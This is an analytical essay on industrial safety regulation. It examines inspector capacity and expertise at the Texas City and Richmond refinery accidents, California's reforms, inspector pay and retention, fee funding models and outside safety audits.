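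A regulator can rely less on generalist inspectors to suspect a problem if it always sends certain documents, such as relief calculations and corrosion reviews, to a specialist. If that took four hours per site, 50 inspections a year would need 200 specialist hours, about a fifth of one person's field time. The specialist would still miss problems that a plant visit would have shown but the documents left out.

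Every NRC inspector learns the same basics and then qualifies in a speciality. A supervisor who assigns an inspector work outside that speciality must check that the inspector meets the standard for that work. Inspecting offshore installations also calls for a mix of skills, because a single specialist could easily miss the combinations of conditions that the National Academies' committee found had led to offshore disasters.

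The case for inspectors matching the company's technical expertise is strongest where the dangerous fault is a technical omission, as at Richmond, and weakest where it is a failure to follow the company's own procedures. Most inspections have to look for both. A sensible minimum is to have someone on the team, or someone who always reviews its evidence, who could write a competent hazard analysis for that type of plant.

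### Inspectors who come from the industry

The quickest way for a regulator to get people with this knowledge is to hire them from the companies. In a young field such as AI, almost everyone who has it probably works for a developer or used to. Former employees may go easy on old colleagues or hope to return to the industry. Even those loyal to the regulator may share the industry's blind spots, because an engineer who has worked near a hazard for 20 years can come to see it as normal.

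The Southwest case gives little support to the fear that inspectors will be too sympathetic to industry, though it is often cited as a warning about closeness between regulator and industry. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel, the federal agency that receives whistleblowers' disclosures, summarised allegations that FAA officials knowingly let the airline act unsafely with few or no repercussions. AVweb reports a "cozy" relationship between Southwest's chief executive and a former acting head of the FAA. But the whistleblowers said that employees in the office overseeing the airline had reported serious concerns. The alleged sympathy was among officials, including senior ones, so careful hiring of inspectors would not have prevented it.

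Defenders of hiring from industry reply that inspectors without industry experience can be misled. A former maintenance manager knows how a plant makes an overdue test look complete and which questions its managers hope nobody will ask. OSHA recommends that even recruits with long experience in process safety take its courses, to learn the agency's procedures and point of view. The NRC has a separate manual chapter on the objectivity of inspectors at the sites they oversee, reissued in March 2025. Pairing a former industry engineer with a career inspector gives the agency a second opinion on what counts as normal, and a written procedure for disagreements lets the career inspector take an objection past a sympathetic manager.

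## What the Chemical Safety Board found before two refinery accidents

The U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) gives the fullest account of how inspectors treated the Texas City and Richmond refineries before their accidents. Congress created the Board through the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act and modelled it on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates aeroplane and train crashes. The CSB investigates why accidents happen and makes recommendations to companies, trade associations, regulators and legislatures, which can decline them. It writes no rules and cannot fine anyone.

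OSHA and the EPA also investigate accidents, but mainly to decide whether a company broke an existing rule. In WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia’s chemical disasters* (2026), Jordan Barab, a former deputy assistant secretary at OSHA, explains that the Board can investigate causes that no rule covers, such as fatigue or poor maintenance. The Board can also examine the regulators, as it did in both refinery cases.

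### Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's Texas City refinery, the third largest in the United States, were restarting a unit after maintenance. The Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes how they pumped flammable liquid into a distillation tower for more than three hours without drawing any off, contrary to the written procedure. At one point the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control screen showed 7.9 feet. The liquid overflowed into a pipe, forced open the relief valves and shot out of the blowdown drum's stack. An idling pickup truck about 25 feet from the drum probably ignited the vapour. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180, and officials ordered 43,000 people to stay indoors.

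OSHA recorded at least ten incidents and ten deaths at the site over the previous 20 years. Three workers died in 2004 alone, but OSHA made no planned inspection that year. The Board found only one planned process safety management (PSM) inspection before the explosion, made in 1998 under a local campaign. All the other visits followed an accident, a complaint, a referral or an inspection of another company at the site. Over the 20 years OSHA cited three wilful and 82 serious violations and collected $77,860 in penalties, an average of less than $4,000 a year.

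After the explosion OSHA found 301 wilful violations, and BP paid a fine of more than $21 million. That count is not directly comparable with the earlier 85, because OSHA counted each instance separately the second time and investigators look harder after 15 deaths than on a routine visit. Even so, there were many violations for inspectors to find before the accident.

The national figures were similar. OSHA's 1992 instruction made the PQV inspection the main way of enforcing the PSM standard. OSHA chose eight industries with many accidents for these inspections. From 1995 to March 2005, federal inspectors carried out nine planned PQV inspections in those industries, none at an oil refinery. State inspectors carried out 48, including six at refineries. The eight industries had 2,816 sites, so at the combined rate, inspecting every site once would have taken about 500 years. OSHA's instruction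 required each of its ten regions to nominate five sites a year, which would have produced about 500 nominations over the decade.

OSHA chose sites for its general safety inspections largely by their injury rates, which are a poor measure of explosion risk because a refinery can prevent most falls and cuts while its relief system deteriorates. The Texas City refinery's rate of recordable injuries was a third of the industry average.

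An official in OSHA's Houston South office told the Board that the agency's only fully trained and experienced PSM team, three or four people, worked there. The Board asked OSHA how many trained inspectors it had, but OSHA did not provide the figure. Texas City is in the Houston area, so if that team already existed before the accident, it was close to the refinery and made no planned visit after 1998. In that case, OSHA would have needed different priorities as well as more specialists.

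A trained inspector could have found some of the faults behind the explosion. The PSM standard required the refinery to keep data sheets for its instruments and the design basis of its relief system. Technicians had no current data sheet for the instrument that misread the level in the tower, and the refinery had not finished the study of the unit's relief valves. An inspector using the 1992 checklists could have asked for both documents and cited BP for not having them.

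But the inspector would also have had to pick the right unit out of the refinery's 30 process units. Inspecting a different unit each year from 1992 to 2004 would have covered 13 of them, with a 43 percent chance of including the one that exploded. The chance of finding the fault was probably higher, because an unfinished relief study in any of the 13 would have been a reason to ask about the others.

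The standard did not cover some other causes. BP set targets to cut the refinery's budget by 25 percent in 1999 and by another 25 percent in 2005. It did not formally review how such cuts would affect safety. The standard did not require a review, because its management of change rules cover equipment, chemicals and procedures but not budgets or staffing.

### How the Board closed its recommendation to OSHA

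In March 2007 the Board recommended that OSHA identify the sites at greatest risk of a catastrophe and inspect them comprehensively, as in a PQV inspection. The Board also recommended that OSHA hire or develop "a sufficient cadre of highly trained and experienced inspectors" and offer more courses.

OSHA ended its 1,000-hour refinery inspections in 2011 because of the resources they took. It told the Board that, to meet the recommendation, it had replaced the PQV method with its changing list of questions (which it called a "gap analysis"), set experience requirements for team leaders, and added two advanced courses to the two it offered in 2007.

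The CSB accepted this in September 2019, twelve and a half years after making the recommendation, and recorded it as "Closed – Acceptable Alternative Action". There is a reasonable case for shorter inspections, because a thorough method protects very few people if it reaches only one site a year. OSHA made about 93 planned chemical inspections a year from 2017 to 2020, compared with roughly one planned PQV inspection a year in the targeted industries before 2005.

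The Board had asked for a group of experienced specialists, but it accepted as evidence the number of people trained and the average number of courses they had taken. Its published reasons do not include how many of those people could lead an inspection, or a comparison of what the two methods find in the same plant. The closed status therefore shows that OSHA answered the recommendation, but not that it now has enough specialists.

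### Richmond, 2012

California's Division of Occupational Safety and Health (Cal/OSHA) was responsible for inspecting Chevron's Richmond refinery under a state PSM standard that was then almost identical to the federal one. When a corroded pipe ruptured there on 6 August 2012, Cal/OSHA's PSM office had seven inspectors and one manager for nearly 1,700 sites, including 14 refineries. Only one of the eight had a technical background, a degree in chemical engineering.

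Between 2006 and the accident, the office made three planned inspections of the refinery and issued no citations or fines. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's 2014 report gave a total of 150 inspector-hours for all three, but its 2022 summary gave an average of 150 hours each. The 2014 figure is more likely to be right because it comes from the investigation itself. The capacity formula can be applied to both figures by assuming that the seven inspectors had 1,000 field hours each, or 7,000 a year.

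| | 150 hours in total | 150 hours each |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per inspection | 50 | 150 |
| Share of a 1,000-hour federal refinery inspection | 5% | 15% |
| Inspections the office could make in a year | 140 | 47 |
| Inspection interval across 1,700 sites | 12 years | 36 years |

Inspecting the 14 refineries at 1,000 hours each would have taken all seven inspectors two years, leaving no time for the other sites. The office was too small to match the federal campaign. It declined to join, saying it already had a dedicated PSM unit.

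The office also spent little of its time on planned refinery inspections. If the other 13 refineries received as many planned inspections as Richmond, the office made about six a year. These would have taken less than 5 percent of its 7,000 hours at 50 hours each, or about 14 percent at 150 hours each. Much of the rest probably went to accidents, complaints and referrals, which California's rules put ahead of planned inspections.

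The Board's 2007 survey of state programmes recorded that California inspected every refinery annually, but the Richmond refinery had three planned inspections in more than six years. The state may have counted visits prompted by complaints, or it may have stopped inspecting annually after 2007.

### Would better inspectors have found the pipe?

The piece of pipe that failed was 52 inches long, in a refinery with many miles of piping, so an inspector measuring pipe walls was very unlikely to find it. But in a 2009 report, Chevron's own specialists had already recommended checking every component of carbon steel piping exposed to this kind of corrosion, and their ranking put the line that later ruptured in the highest priority group. They repeated the recommendation in a company newsletter in 2010, but managers at Richmond did not carry it out. An inspector might have learned all this in an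 hour by interviewing the corrosion specialists.

Finding other clues took auditing skill more than engineering skill. In January 2007 the same type of corrosion had burst another pipe in the same unit and started a fire. Chevron then wrote to the county's hazardous materials programme that it had upgraded the unit's piping, but it had replaced only the short section that failed. An inspector who compared the letter with the drawings or the maintenance records would have found the discrepancy.

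In November 2011 Cal/OSHA investigated a complaint about unsafe conditions in the refinery's lube oil plant, which receives feed from the unit that later failed. Many workers were worried about the corrosion they were finding, and one said that anyone who raised an issue more than once was labelled a "pest". Cal/OSHA issued no citation, and the Board found no evidence that it took the matter further. Inspectors therefore had a warning about corrosion nine months before the rupture, though the warning concerned a different part of the refinery. A corrosion specialist on the team would have been more likely to ask where else the same oil flowed.

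All of this suggests that more capable inspectors could have learned of the danger, but it is less clear what they could have made Chevron do. California's rule did not require a damage mechanism review, a study of every way a process can weaken its equipment, such as corrosion and cracking. The Chemical Safety Board's *Status Change Summary* (2018) lists this gap beside the failure of Chevron's hazard analysis team to identify the corrosion. The hazard analysis met the rule by listing safeguards, without evidence that they worked.

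The rule on equipment maintenance gave inspectors more to enforce, because it required companies to follow good engineering practice in inspections and tests. After the accident, Cal/OSHA cited Chevron twice for not following the American Petroleum Institute's guide to this type of corrosion. But the Board doubted that the citations would hold up, because the guide uses "should" and never "shall" when it describes what companies are to do. Cal/OSHA could have issued the same citations before the accident, but they would have had the same legal weakness.

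Contra Costa County, which runs its own accident-prevention programme, provides the nearest thing to a test of better inspectors. It had five engineers for about 45 sites, or nine each, while Cal/OSHA's inspectors had about 240 sites each. All five had engineering degrees and two had worked in refineries. They audited the Richmond refinery in February 2011, 18 months before the rupture. The Board found nothing in their most recent audit about sulfidation corrosion, risk reduction or whether the safeguards worked.

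The county's engineers had turned each legal requirement into a question in a database, so they looked mainly for violations. They could also recommend improvements that the law did not require, but they told the Board that they did not do so often enough. This was only one audit, and the engineers may not have included a corrosion specialist, but it counts against the idea that California needed only more inspectors and better-qualified ones.

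EPA inspectors took a different approach when they visited the refinery in 2010. They looked for hydrogen attack, a type of damage to hot steel, because it had killed seven workers at a refinery in Washington state that April. They did not need a rule that named hydrogen attack to ask about it. With only two or three days on site, they focused on that mechanism and not on sulfidation corrosion, which specialists knew just as well but which had not recently killed anyone.

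A simple model shows how the effects of rules and capacity depend on each other. Suppose an inspector has a 50 percent chance of examining the right unit and a 40 percent chance of recognising the danger there, and the law gives the inspector a 20 percent chance of then getting the company to replace the pipe. The chance of preventing the accident is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2, or 4 percent.

| Change | Chance of preventing the accident |
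|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| More inspectors, who always examine the unit | 8% |
| Better inspectors, who recognise the danger 80 percent of the time | 8% |
| More and better inspectors | 16% |
| A rule that always forces the replacement | 20% |
| More and better inspectors, and the stronger rule | 80% |

These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the 20 percent chance of persuading Chevron without a new rule. British officials told the Board that competent inspectors can persuade companies to make improvements they would rather avoid. If more and better inspectors persuaded Chevron half the time, the result would be 40 percent rather than 16. But Chevron's managers had already disregarded their own experts for years, so inspectors probably would not have persuaded them easily.

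A stronger rule would also have helped the inspectors recognise the danger. If the law requires a written corrosion review, inspectors can easily notice when one is missing, though it still takes an expert to detect a bad review.

The known faults at the two refineries fall into different groups:

| Fault | Did the rule require more? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Texas City: relief study not finished | Yes | Capacity |
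| Texas City: no current data sheet for the level instrument | Yes | Capacity |
| Texas City: no safety review of budget and staff cuts | No | Rule |
| Richmond: no review of corrosion | No | Rule |
| Richmond: replacement limited to a short section | No, the review itself was enough | Rule |
| Richmond: recommended checks of every component not done | Disputed | Both |

Texas City is better evidence than Richmond that too few trained inspectors can leave a dangerous plant unchecked. Richmond's inspectors were also few and mostly lacked technical training, but the rule would have limited better-trained inspectors too. The Board's 2014 report blamed both the staffing and the rule, and the Richmond evidence does not show how much each contributed to the failure. The Board investigated these refineries because they had accidents, so the record of California's 13 other refineries, which had the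 same rule and the same small office, would be a useful comparison.

### What California changed

California expanded its capacity to inspect refineries and strengthened the rule. Its 2013–14 budget let the state charge refineries a fee to pay for at least 15 new posts in the PSM unit. If 15 inspectors spent all their field time on the 14 refineries, each refinery would receive about 1,070 inspector-hours a year. That is slightly more than federal inspectors spent on their single inspection of each refinery in the campaign that ended in 2011.

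The new posts did not quickly lead to inspections at that level. In November 2017 Cal/OSHA told the Chemical Safety Board's staff that a team of five would visit every refinery for a PQV inspection, according to the Board's *Status Change Summary* on safety indicators. As of May 2020, neither of Chevron's two Californian refineries, Richmond and El Segundo, had received one, according to the Board's *Status Change Summary* on Chevron's own reporting. Cal/OSHA explained for a later *Status Change Summary* that in 2020 and most of 2021 its refinery inspectors helped other offices with Covid-19 inspections and did no PQV inspections. It planned to restart them in 2022.

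Richmond therefore had no PQV inspection under the state's new refinery rule for about four years after the rule took effect in October 2017. The pandemic was a good reason to move staff, but it accounts for less than half of that period. The state had found the money and hired specialists, some with more than 18 years of refinery experience, but it still gave planned inspections the lowest priority.

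The rule changed more than the inspections did. Since October 2017 it has required Californian refineries to carry out damage mechanism reviews, analyse whether their safeguards work and review the safety effects of organisational changes. Under that rule, an inspector could have cited Chevron for failing to consider corrosion.

The rule does not require refineries to send their hazard analyses to Cal/OSHA, nor does it require Cal/OSHA to review them or make inspections. In its July 2021 *Recommendations Status Change Summary*, the Chemical Safety Board nevertheless closed its recommendation on these points as met by alternative means, reasoning that the state can already ask for the analyses and inspect whenever it wants. But Cal/OSHA could also inspect before 2012, and it made only three short planned visits to Richmond. A legal minimum number of inspections, as in the Seveso III Directive,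 would make it harder for an agency to postpone them.

### Disagreement over the safety case

In the May 2014 version of their report, the Board's investigators asked California to go further and adopt a safety case system, in which technically competent officials would require any necessary improvements before accepting a refinery's safety case.

Board members moved to postpone the proposal in January 2014, and the staff included a written response to the motion in their May version. The Board did not mention the safety case in the text it finally adopted. It asked California to improve its existing PSM rules and kept the goal of reducing risk to as low as reasonably practicable. Officials would still review each hazard analysis, but the text does not require them to accept it before the refinery can rely on it.

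The difference affects staffing because an official who must accept or reject every safety case has to finish a detailed assessment each time, while one who only has to review a hazard analysis can do it quickly when short of time. The investigators wrote that their proposal would need "a commitment of extensive resources". The state had eight people in its PSM office two years earlier, so a board member could reasonably doubt that the regulator would be ready.

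### The recommendations and the Board in 2026

The Board has now closed all its main recommendations on inspection in these two cases.

| Recommendation | Closed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA: more comprehensive inspections and more specialists (2007) | September 2019 | Question lists and more training, instead of PQV inspections |
| California: damage mechanism reviews (2013) | May 2018 | Included in the 2017 refinery rule |
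| California: stronger refinery rules and regulator (2014) | July 2021 | The 2017 rule, without mandatory review or inspection by the state |
| California: competitive pay for inspectors (2014) | April 2022 | The state compared its pay with the industry's |
| California: safety indicators (2014) | March 2026 | Yearly public reports, and new questions for inspectors |

Two members voted on the latest of these decisions, which Steven Messer, the Board's acting general counsel, recorded in a memorandum (Messer (2026), in *Board Action Report*). The accompanying summary describes revised checklists and training for Cal/OSHA's inspectors but does not state how many refineries they have inspected using them.

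The Board had only two members at about that time. Representative Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, quoted in Common Dreams' *Profits Over Safety*, said in May 2026 that it had three vacancies. The Board also has fewer than 50 staff, so a few departures can slow its investigations.

The Trump administration has proposed closing the Chemical Safety Board, which it argues duplicates the EPA's work. It has asked Congress to give the Board no money for the second year in a row, according to KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026). Congress had kept the Board's funding at about $14 million for fiscal year 2026.

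Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board* reports that a House bill would have reduced the Board's budget from $14.4 million to about $8.2 million for fiscal year 2027. If the staff shrank in proportion, it would fall from 50 people to about 28. The bill came up shortly after a tank at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, failed on 26 May 2026 and killed 11 people, an accident the Board was investigating. In June the House Appropriations Committee approved $14 million instead, according to KIRO 7. The full House, the Senate and the president still had to agree. The budget has stayed flat since 2023, so even if it is fully renewed, it pays for less work each year.

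The argument that the Board duplicates other agencies' work has some force for the technical cause of an accident, which OSHA and the EPA also investigate, but it is weaker for the performance of the regulators. At Texas City, OSHA found 301 violations by BP, while the Board counted OSHA's own planned inspections. The EPA's Inspector General has published similar findings about EPA inspectors, so the Board is not the only body that can evaluate regulators. But the Inspector General examined a programme, while the Board can start from a particular accident and trace what each inspector had looked at beforehand.

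The Board also tracks whether companies and regulators act on its recommendations. In March 2026, 119 of its 1,035 recommendations were still open, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *CSB Updated the Status of 8 Investigation Recommendations* (2026). If Congress closed the Board without assigning this tracking to another agency, nobody would be responsible for it.

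## How regulators pay for and keep specialist inspectors

An engineer who can spot a faulty relief calculation is as valuable to a refinery as to the agency that inspects it, and the refinery can usually pay more. The agency has to pay the engineer on a scale that also covers many jobs that industry doesn't compete for. It often pays for the inspector's training too, and may lose the inspector just when that training should start to bring results.

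The US Department of the Interior, which oversees oil and gas drilling on federal land and in federal waters, has struggled for years to recruit and keep specialist staff. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2014), which audits federal agencies for Congress, people who applied to inspect wells in North Dakota during its shale boom could earn 60 to 70 percent more at an oil company. Interior's Bureau of Land Management, which covers onshore drilling, lost 21.7 percent of its petroleum engineers in fiscal year 2012, when the federal average for all jobs was 9.1 percent. Between 2010 and 2012 it lost 21.2 percent a year in the five offices that received the most drilling applications, compared with 11.4 percent in the others.

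The Bureau needs 12 to 18 months to recruit, train and certify a new engineer or inspector, according to GAO's *Oil and Gas Oversight* (2016). An office with 20 posts that loses four people a year and takes 15 months to replace each one would have, on average, five posts (4 × 1.25) without a certified person. The Bureau took an average of 149 days to hire an inspector in 2012, and the federal target is 80 days. In the example office, meeting that target would reduce the average number of posts without a certified person to about four, while halving departures would reduce it to two and a half.

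In 2013 the Bureau began requiring inspectors who leave within two years of certification to repay the cost of their training, about $48,000. This probably delays some departures. But an inspector who earns, for example, $60,000 and moves to a job that pays 65 percent more would earn an extra $39,000 a year, enough to cover the repayment in about 15 months. The new employer may also offer to pay it.

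Salaries do not explain every departure. GAO found no significant pay gap for natural resource specialists, who assess the environmental effects of drilling, but in its later analysis they were more likely to leave than inspectors were. Officials in the Bureau's field offices told GAO that some specialists had left for other federal agencies where they could make more use of their training in subjects such as biology.

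Of 20 Interior Department offices with inspector vacancies in 2012, 13 said they had done fewer inspections as a result, and nine said their inspections had been less thorough.

### California's pay gap

After the Richmond accident, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board compared regulators' salaries with those of the refinery staff who would deal with an inspector. The figures leave out bonuses, pensions and other benefits.

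| Employer | Average salary, 2012 | Gap below refinery staff |
|---|---|---|
| Chevron's Richmond refinery | $187,630 | – |
| EPA | $125,000 | 33% |
| Cal/OSHA | $100,536 | 46% |
| Contra Costa County | $96,875 | 48% |

Cal/OSHA would have had to raise salaries by 87 percent to match the refinery's. The county paid the least, yet its inspectors had stronger technical qualifications than Cal/OSHA's, so pay only partly determines whom a regulator can hire.

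In 2014 the Board recommended that California pay its inspectors competitively and regularly review whether their pay was still competitive. The state responded with a market survey from December 2021. An inspector in Cal/OSHA's refinery unit earned $124,512, about 10 percent less than the $138,280 earned by the average chemical engineer in the petroleum industry.

The pay gap appears to have narrowed from 46 percent to 10, mostly because the comparison changed. The Board had compared Cal/OSHA's salary with the pay of staff at one refinery, while the state used an industry average. Cal/OSHA's salary rose 24 percent between 2012 and 2021, but it was still 34 percent below what Chevron's staff had earned in 2012.

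Each pay comparison applies to a different kind of recruit. The industry average is a fair guide to what an engineer with a few years' experience could earn elsewhere. The people who would deal with inspectors at Richmond were probably more senior, and an agency that wants inspectors who can challenge them has to compete for equally senior people.

Cal/OSHA also argued that its benefits were better than the industry's. Its pension is worth up to 2.5 percent of salary for each year of service, compared with 2 percent in the petroleum industry. After 20 years, the state covers medical, dental and vision care for the inspector and a spouse, while the industry covers only the employee's medical care. The state pays half the cost of its coverage for inspectors with more than ten years of service.

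In 2016 the state valued its benefits at about 34 percent of salary. If that was still true in 2021, the inspector's total package was worth about $166,800. An average industry engineer would have needed benefits worth 21 percent of salary to match it, so the state's argument is plausible when the inspector is compared with that engineer. It doesn't hold for Chevron's staff, who earned more than $166,800 in salary alone.

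The benefits mainly reward people who stay. If both pensions are based on the 2021 salaries, an inspector who retires after 25 years receives about $77,800 a year and the industry engineer about $69,100. An inspector who leaves after five years has earned $13,768 a year less than the industry engineer, for a pension only about $1,700 a year higher. An engineer who expects to change jobs may therefore reasonably give more weight to salary than to the pension.

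The CSB accepted the state's argument and closed the recommendation in April 2022. Its published reasons include the state's statement that it had been able to recruit and retain engineers, but no figures for turnover or vacancies.

### Vacancies at Cal/OSHA

In fiscal year 2023–24, 32 percent of Cal/OSHA's posts were vacant, according to the California State Auditor's *The Division of Occupational Safety and Health* (2025). The rate was higher in the branch that carries out inspections. The division had more than 800 posts (CalMatters, 2025), so over 250 were vacant.

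Nearly all of the 24 regional and district managers the auditors interviewed said that with full staffing they would have made more on-site inspections and inspected more thoroughly. Managers have a reason to ask for more staff, but the auditors also reviewed the files of 30 complaints that Cal/OSHA had handled without a visit, and they questioned the decision not to inspect in nine of them.

The shortage continued into 2026. *What happened to Cal/OSHA* (2026), in the industrial safety trade magazine ISHN, reports 95 vacant inspector posts on 31 January and a total of 288 inspectors. If 288 is the number of posts, 33 percent were vacant, leaving 193 inspectors. If it is the number of people employed, the vacancy rate was 25 percent. The state had cut the 2025–26 enforcement budget by $16 million, after the governor proposed a cut of $21 million.

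These figures cover the whole division, and the refinery unit is a small part of it. Most Cal/OSHA inspectors visit workplaces such as building sites, farms and warehouses, and oil companies do not compete for them, so refinery salaries cannot explain most of the vacancies. Confined Space's *The Sad Decline in Cal/OSHA's Worker Protection* (2026) attributes the fall in on-site inspections partly to the state's failure to use all the money available. If that is right, a larger budget alone would not fill the posts.

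### Special pay after Deepwater Horizon

The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in April 2010 killed 11 people and caused the largest marine oil spill in US history. The Interior Department then split up the agency responsible for offshore drilling. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) took over inspections and drilling permits, and the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) took over leasing.

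Interior asked for permission to pay specialists in the Gulf of Mexico more than the federal pay scale allowed. The Office of Personnel Management, which administers the scale, declined because of a federal pay freeze. Congress then approved a 25 percent increase in basic pay for petroleum engineers, geologists and geophysicists in the region, starting in fiscal year 2012. The increase replaced the usual supplement for expensive areas, so staff in one Texas office, where the supplement was already higher, gained nothing.

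This first pay increase left out inspectors, but their number still grew by a third, from about 67 in 2010 to 89 in 2012. The growth came from new posts that Interior had created after the accident, many of them filled at ordinary pay. GAO estimated that 14 additional inspectors gave BSEE the capacity to visit all or almost all production facilities in the Gulf every year.

Interior applied for wider special pay rates in November 2014 and received the last approval in March 2016. The new rates allowed up to 35 percent above basic pay for important oil and gas jobs in 11 states. By then oil companies were hiring less, so Interior had less need for them. *Special Salary Rates*, a government page archived in 2017, lists rates for inspection posts, and BSEE still advertises special rates for inspectors in the Gulf.

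Evidence of the effect of higher pay on vacancies is mixed. According to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*, a newsletter for federal employees, BOEM used the 25 percent rate to hire 14 people but still had 15 vacancies with funding and another 10 without, which an official attributed to sequestration, the automatic federal budget cuts of 2013.

GAO tested how pay affects departures using data on about 29,000 federal employees hired between 2003 and 2014 into the same kinds of jobs. Its model accounted for age, location, occupation and length of service. Each additional $1,000 of salary lowered the odds of leaving by about 2 percent according to the report's text, or 1.6 percent according to its results table. A raise of $25,000 would therefore lower the odds by about 33 to 40 percent.

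At the Bureau of Land Management, nearly half of the petroleum engineers who left in 2012 resigned, and most of the others retired or transferred. If a $25,000 raise prevented a third to 40 percent of those resignations, the attrition rate would fall from 21.7 percent to about 17 or 18 percent. That would be a worthwhile reduction, but the rate would still be almost twice the federal average.

GAO also found that more people left when the energy industry was growing. In the model, a 30 percent rise in energy companies' share prices increased the odds of leaving by about 9 percent, roughly as much as a $5,400 pay cut. This probably understates the effect on oil and gas inspectors, because the model includes biologists and environmental specialists across the government, and oil companies compete less to hire them.

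Among the other kinds of pay, retention payments and help with student loans had the strongest effects. Between 2012 and 2014, the two bureaus that inspect wells raised the number of staff receiving retention payments from 14 to 346. But recipients must agree to stay for a set period, and people who already plan to stay are the most likely to agree. The model may therefore overstate how much the payments persuade people to stay.

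According to GAO, Interior later reviewed its data for 2016 to 2018, reported a net gain in important oil and gas staff across the three bureaus, and attributed the gain to special pay rates. Officials had earlier said that the industry's downturn also helped them hire, so the net gain alone does not show how much the special rates contributed.

Special rates can also move specialists from one agency to another without increasing their total number. The Bureau of Land Management (BLM) could offer natural resource specialists up to 35 percent more, while BOEM had not requested the rate for its own specialists. Some BOEM managers told GAO that they had not known they could. Interior replied that its greatest need was in North Dakota, where BOEM has no office, but BLM also offered the rate in other states.

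### Who bears the cost

Money for higher pay and more posts can come from taxpayers or from the companies under inspection.

**General taxation** pays for federal OSHA and the EPA's inspectors. OSHA also contributes up to half the cost of approved state programmes such as California's. Taxpayers bear the cost even though the companies create the risk, and a budget cut does not reduce the number of hazardous sites. Cutting $10 million from a tax-funded agency saves the government the full $10 million, which makes the agency's budget easy to cut.

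**A fee on each refinery** pays for the inspection posts, at least 15 of them, that California added after the Richmond accident. At the 2016 maximum of $143,337 per inspector in salary and benefits, 15 posts cost about $2.15 million a year, or $154,000 for each of the 14 refineries, before travel and overheads. If the law reserves the money for these posts, the fee protects them from cuts in general spending. It does not guarantee that the inspectors spend their time at refineries, and California's were transferred to Covid-19 work. When a refinery closes, the others have to pay more or the unit has to shrink.

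Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) bills chemical companies **by the hour** for assessing and inspecting their sites. At an illustrative £200 an hour, a safety case that takes 100 to 300 hours to assess would cost the company £20,000 to £60,000. In 2014 the U.S. Chemical Safety Board reported that HSE recovered about 40 percent of its costs, mainly from the nuclear, offshore and chemical industries. HSE's budget was £308 million, so companies paid about £123 million.

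Under this system, a hiring freeze can cost the government money. An inspector who bills 1,000 hours a year at £200 an hour brings in £200,000, probably more than the agency saves by leaving the post empty. But an agency can charge only for work done, so one that has already lost its specialists can't use the charges to rebuild until it has hired new ones.

A **levy** is a compulsory charge that the government sets in advance, for example by type of installation, regardless of how much time inspectors spend there. Australia's offshore regulator, NOPSEMA, relies on levies from the companies it oversees. Levies give the regulator a predictable income that does not depend on the government's budget, but that income falls if the industry shrinks. If 100 installations each pay $300,000 and 20 of them close, income falls from $30 million to $24 million unless the government raises the levy by a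 quarter. The remaining installations may also be older and need more attention.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses **near-full cost recovery**. According to the Board, the law in 2014 required it to recover at least 90 percent of its budget from licensing and inspection fees. Congress still approves the budget and can cut it, but a $10 million cut would save taxpayers only about $1 million.

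Charging companies fees does not by itself raise inspectors' pay. California's refinery fee paid for more posts, but the Board noted that Cal/OSHA salaries were still capped. HSE paid its onshore specialists about $86,000 to $102,000 in 2011 and 2012, roughly what Cal/OSHA paid, and its top two grades of offshore inspectors $116,000 to $148,000. Many of the NRC's technical staff earned salaries at the top of the federal scale, which was $123,758 to $155,500 in Washington in 2012. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the government's nuclear weapons sites and has no licence holders to charge, paid at the same level from a taxpayer-funded budget. An agency can therefore pay well without fees if the law allows higher salaries and the legislature provides the money.

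### Fees and independence

Critics of fee funding worry that a regulator will be lenient with the companies that pay it. That risk depends on whether a company can reduce its payment by complaining or switch to another regulator. A refinery in California can't choose another state regulator, and the amount it pays does not depend on the result of an inspection. Under hourly charges, the regulator earns more from longer inspections, so complaints about padded bills are more likely than shortened visits.

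The risk is greater when few sites pay an agency's fees. If California ordered one of its 14 refineries to close, it would lose about 7 percent of the fee income unless it charged the others more. A manager who wanted to protect the unit's jobs would have a reason not to order the closure. The government can remove most of this incentive by setting the unit's budget first and then dividing the cost among the remaining sites.

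Companies can also press for a lower fee, since they know what the regulator costs them. Taxpayer funding has a similar weakness, because companies can lobby legislators to cut an agency's budget without mentioning any particular inspection. The Board described the British and American nuclear fees as a strength, but it did not compare how strictly fee-funded and tax-funded inspectors enforce the rules. Current and former HSE staff told the Board that companies thought competent inspectors added significant value to their business. Those staff had an interest in that view, but a company that pays by the hour has a reason to want an inspector who understands the plant.

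The Chemical Safety Board also asked California to secure lasting funds for an independent and technically competent regulator. When the Board closed that recommendation in 2021, its explanation covered the new refinery rule and the state's inspection powers but did not mention funding. In 2025 the state cut Cal/OSHA's enforcement budget.

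## What outside auditors can and cannot take over

A regulator that cannot hire enough specialists can require companies to pay private auditors to check their safety management. This costs the regulator little, and the auditors may know more about a plant than the regulator's own inspectors. But the regulator still needs some skilled staff to judge whether an auditor's report is honest and competent.

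### Who chooses, pays and sees the report

The PSM standard requires companies to audit themselves every three years. The company pays for the audit and can hire a consultant or use its own engineers, provided that at least one of them knows the process. OSHA sees the report only if an inspector visits and asks for it. The RMP rule has a similar audit requirement. Based on OSHA's estimate of 8,970 sites, companies should complete about 2,990 PSM audits a year, 16 times the number of chemical inspections federal OSHA made annually in 2017–2020.

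The EPA's RMP rule, as amended in 2024, requires an outside auditor to do or lead the audit after a site has had one reportable accident. The current text is in *Third-party audits* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. The company picks the auditor and decides whether the auditor has the required knowledge, experience and training. The auditor may not profit from the audit's outcome beyond the fee, or take a job with the company for two years afterwards. Site staff may join the audit team.

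The auditor gives the report to the company, which has 90 days to decide how to respond to each finding and must also inform its board's audit committee. The company keeps the report at the site, and the audit rules do not require it to send the EPA a copy.

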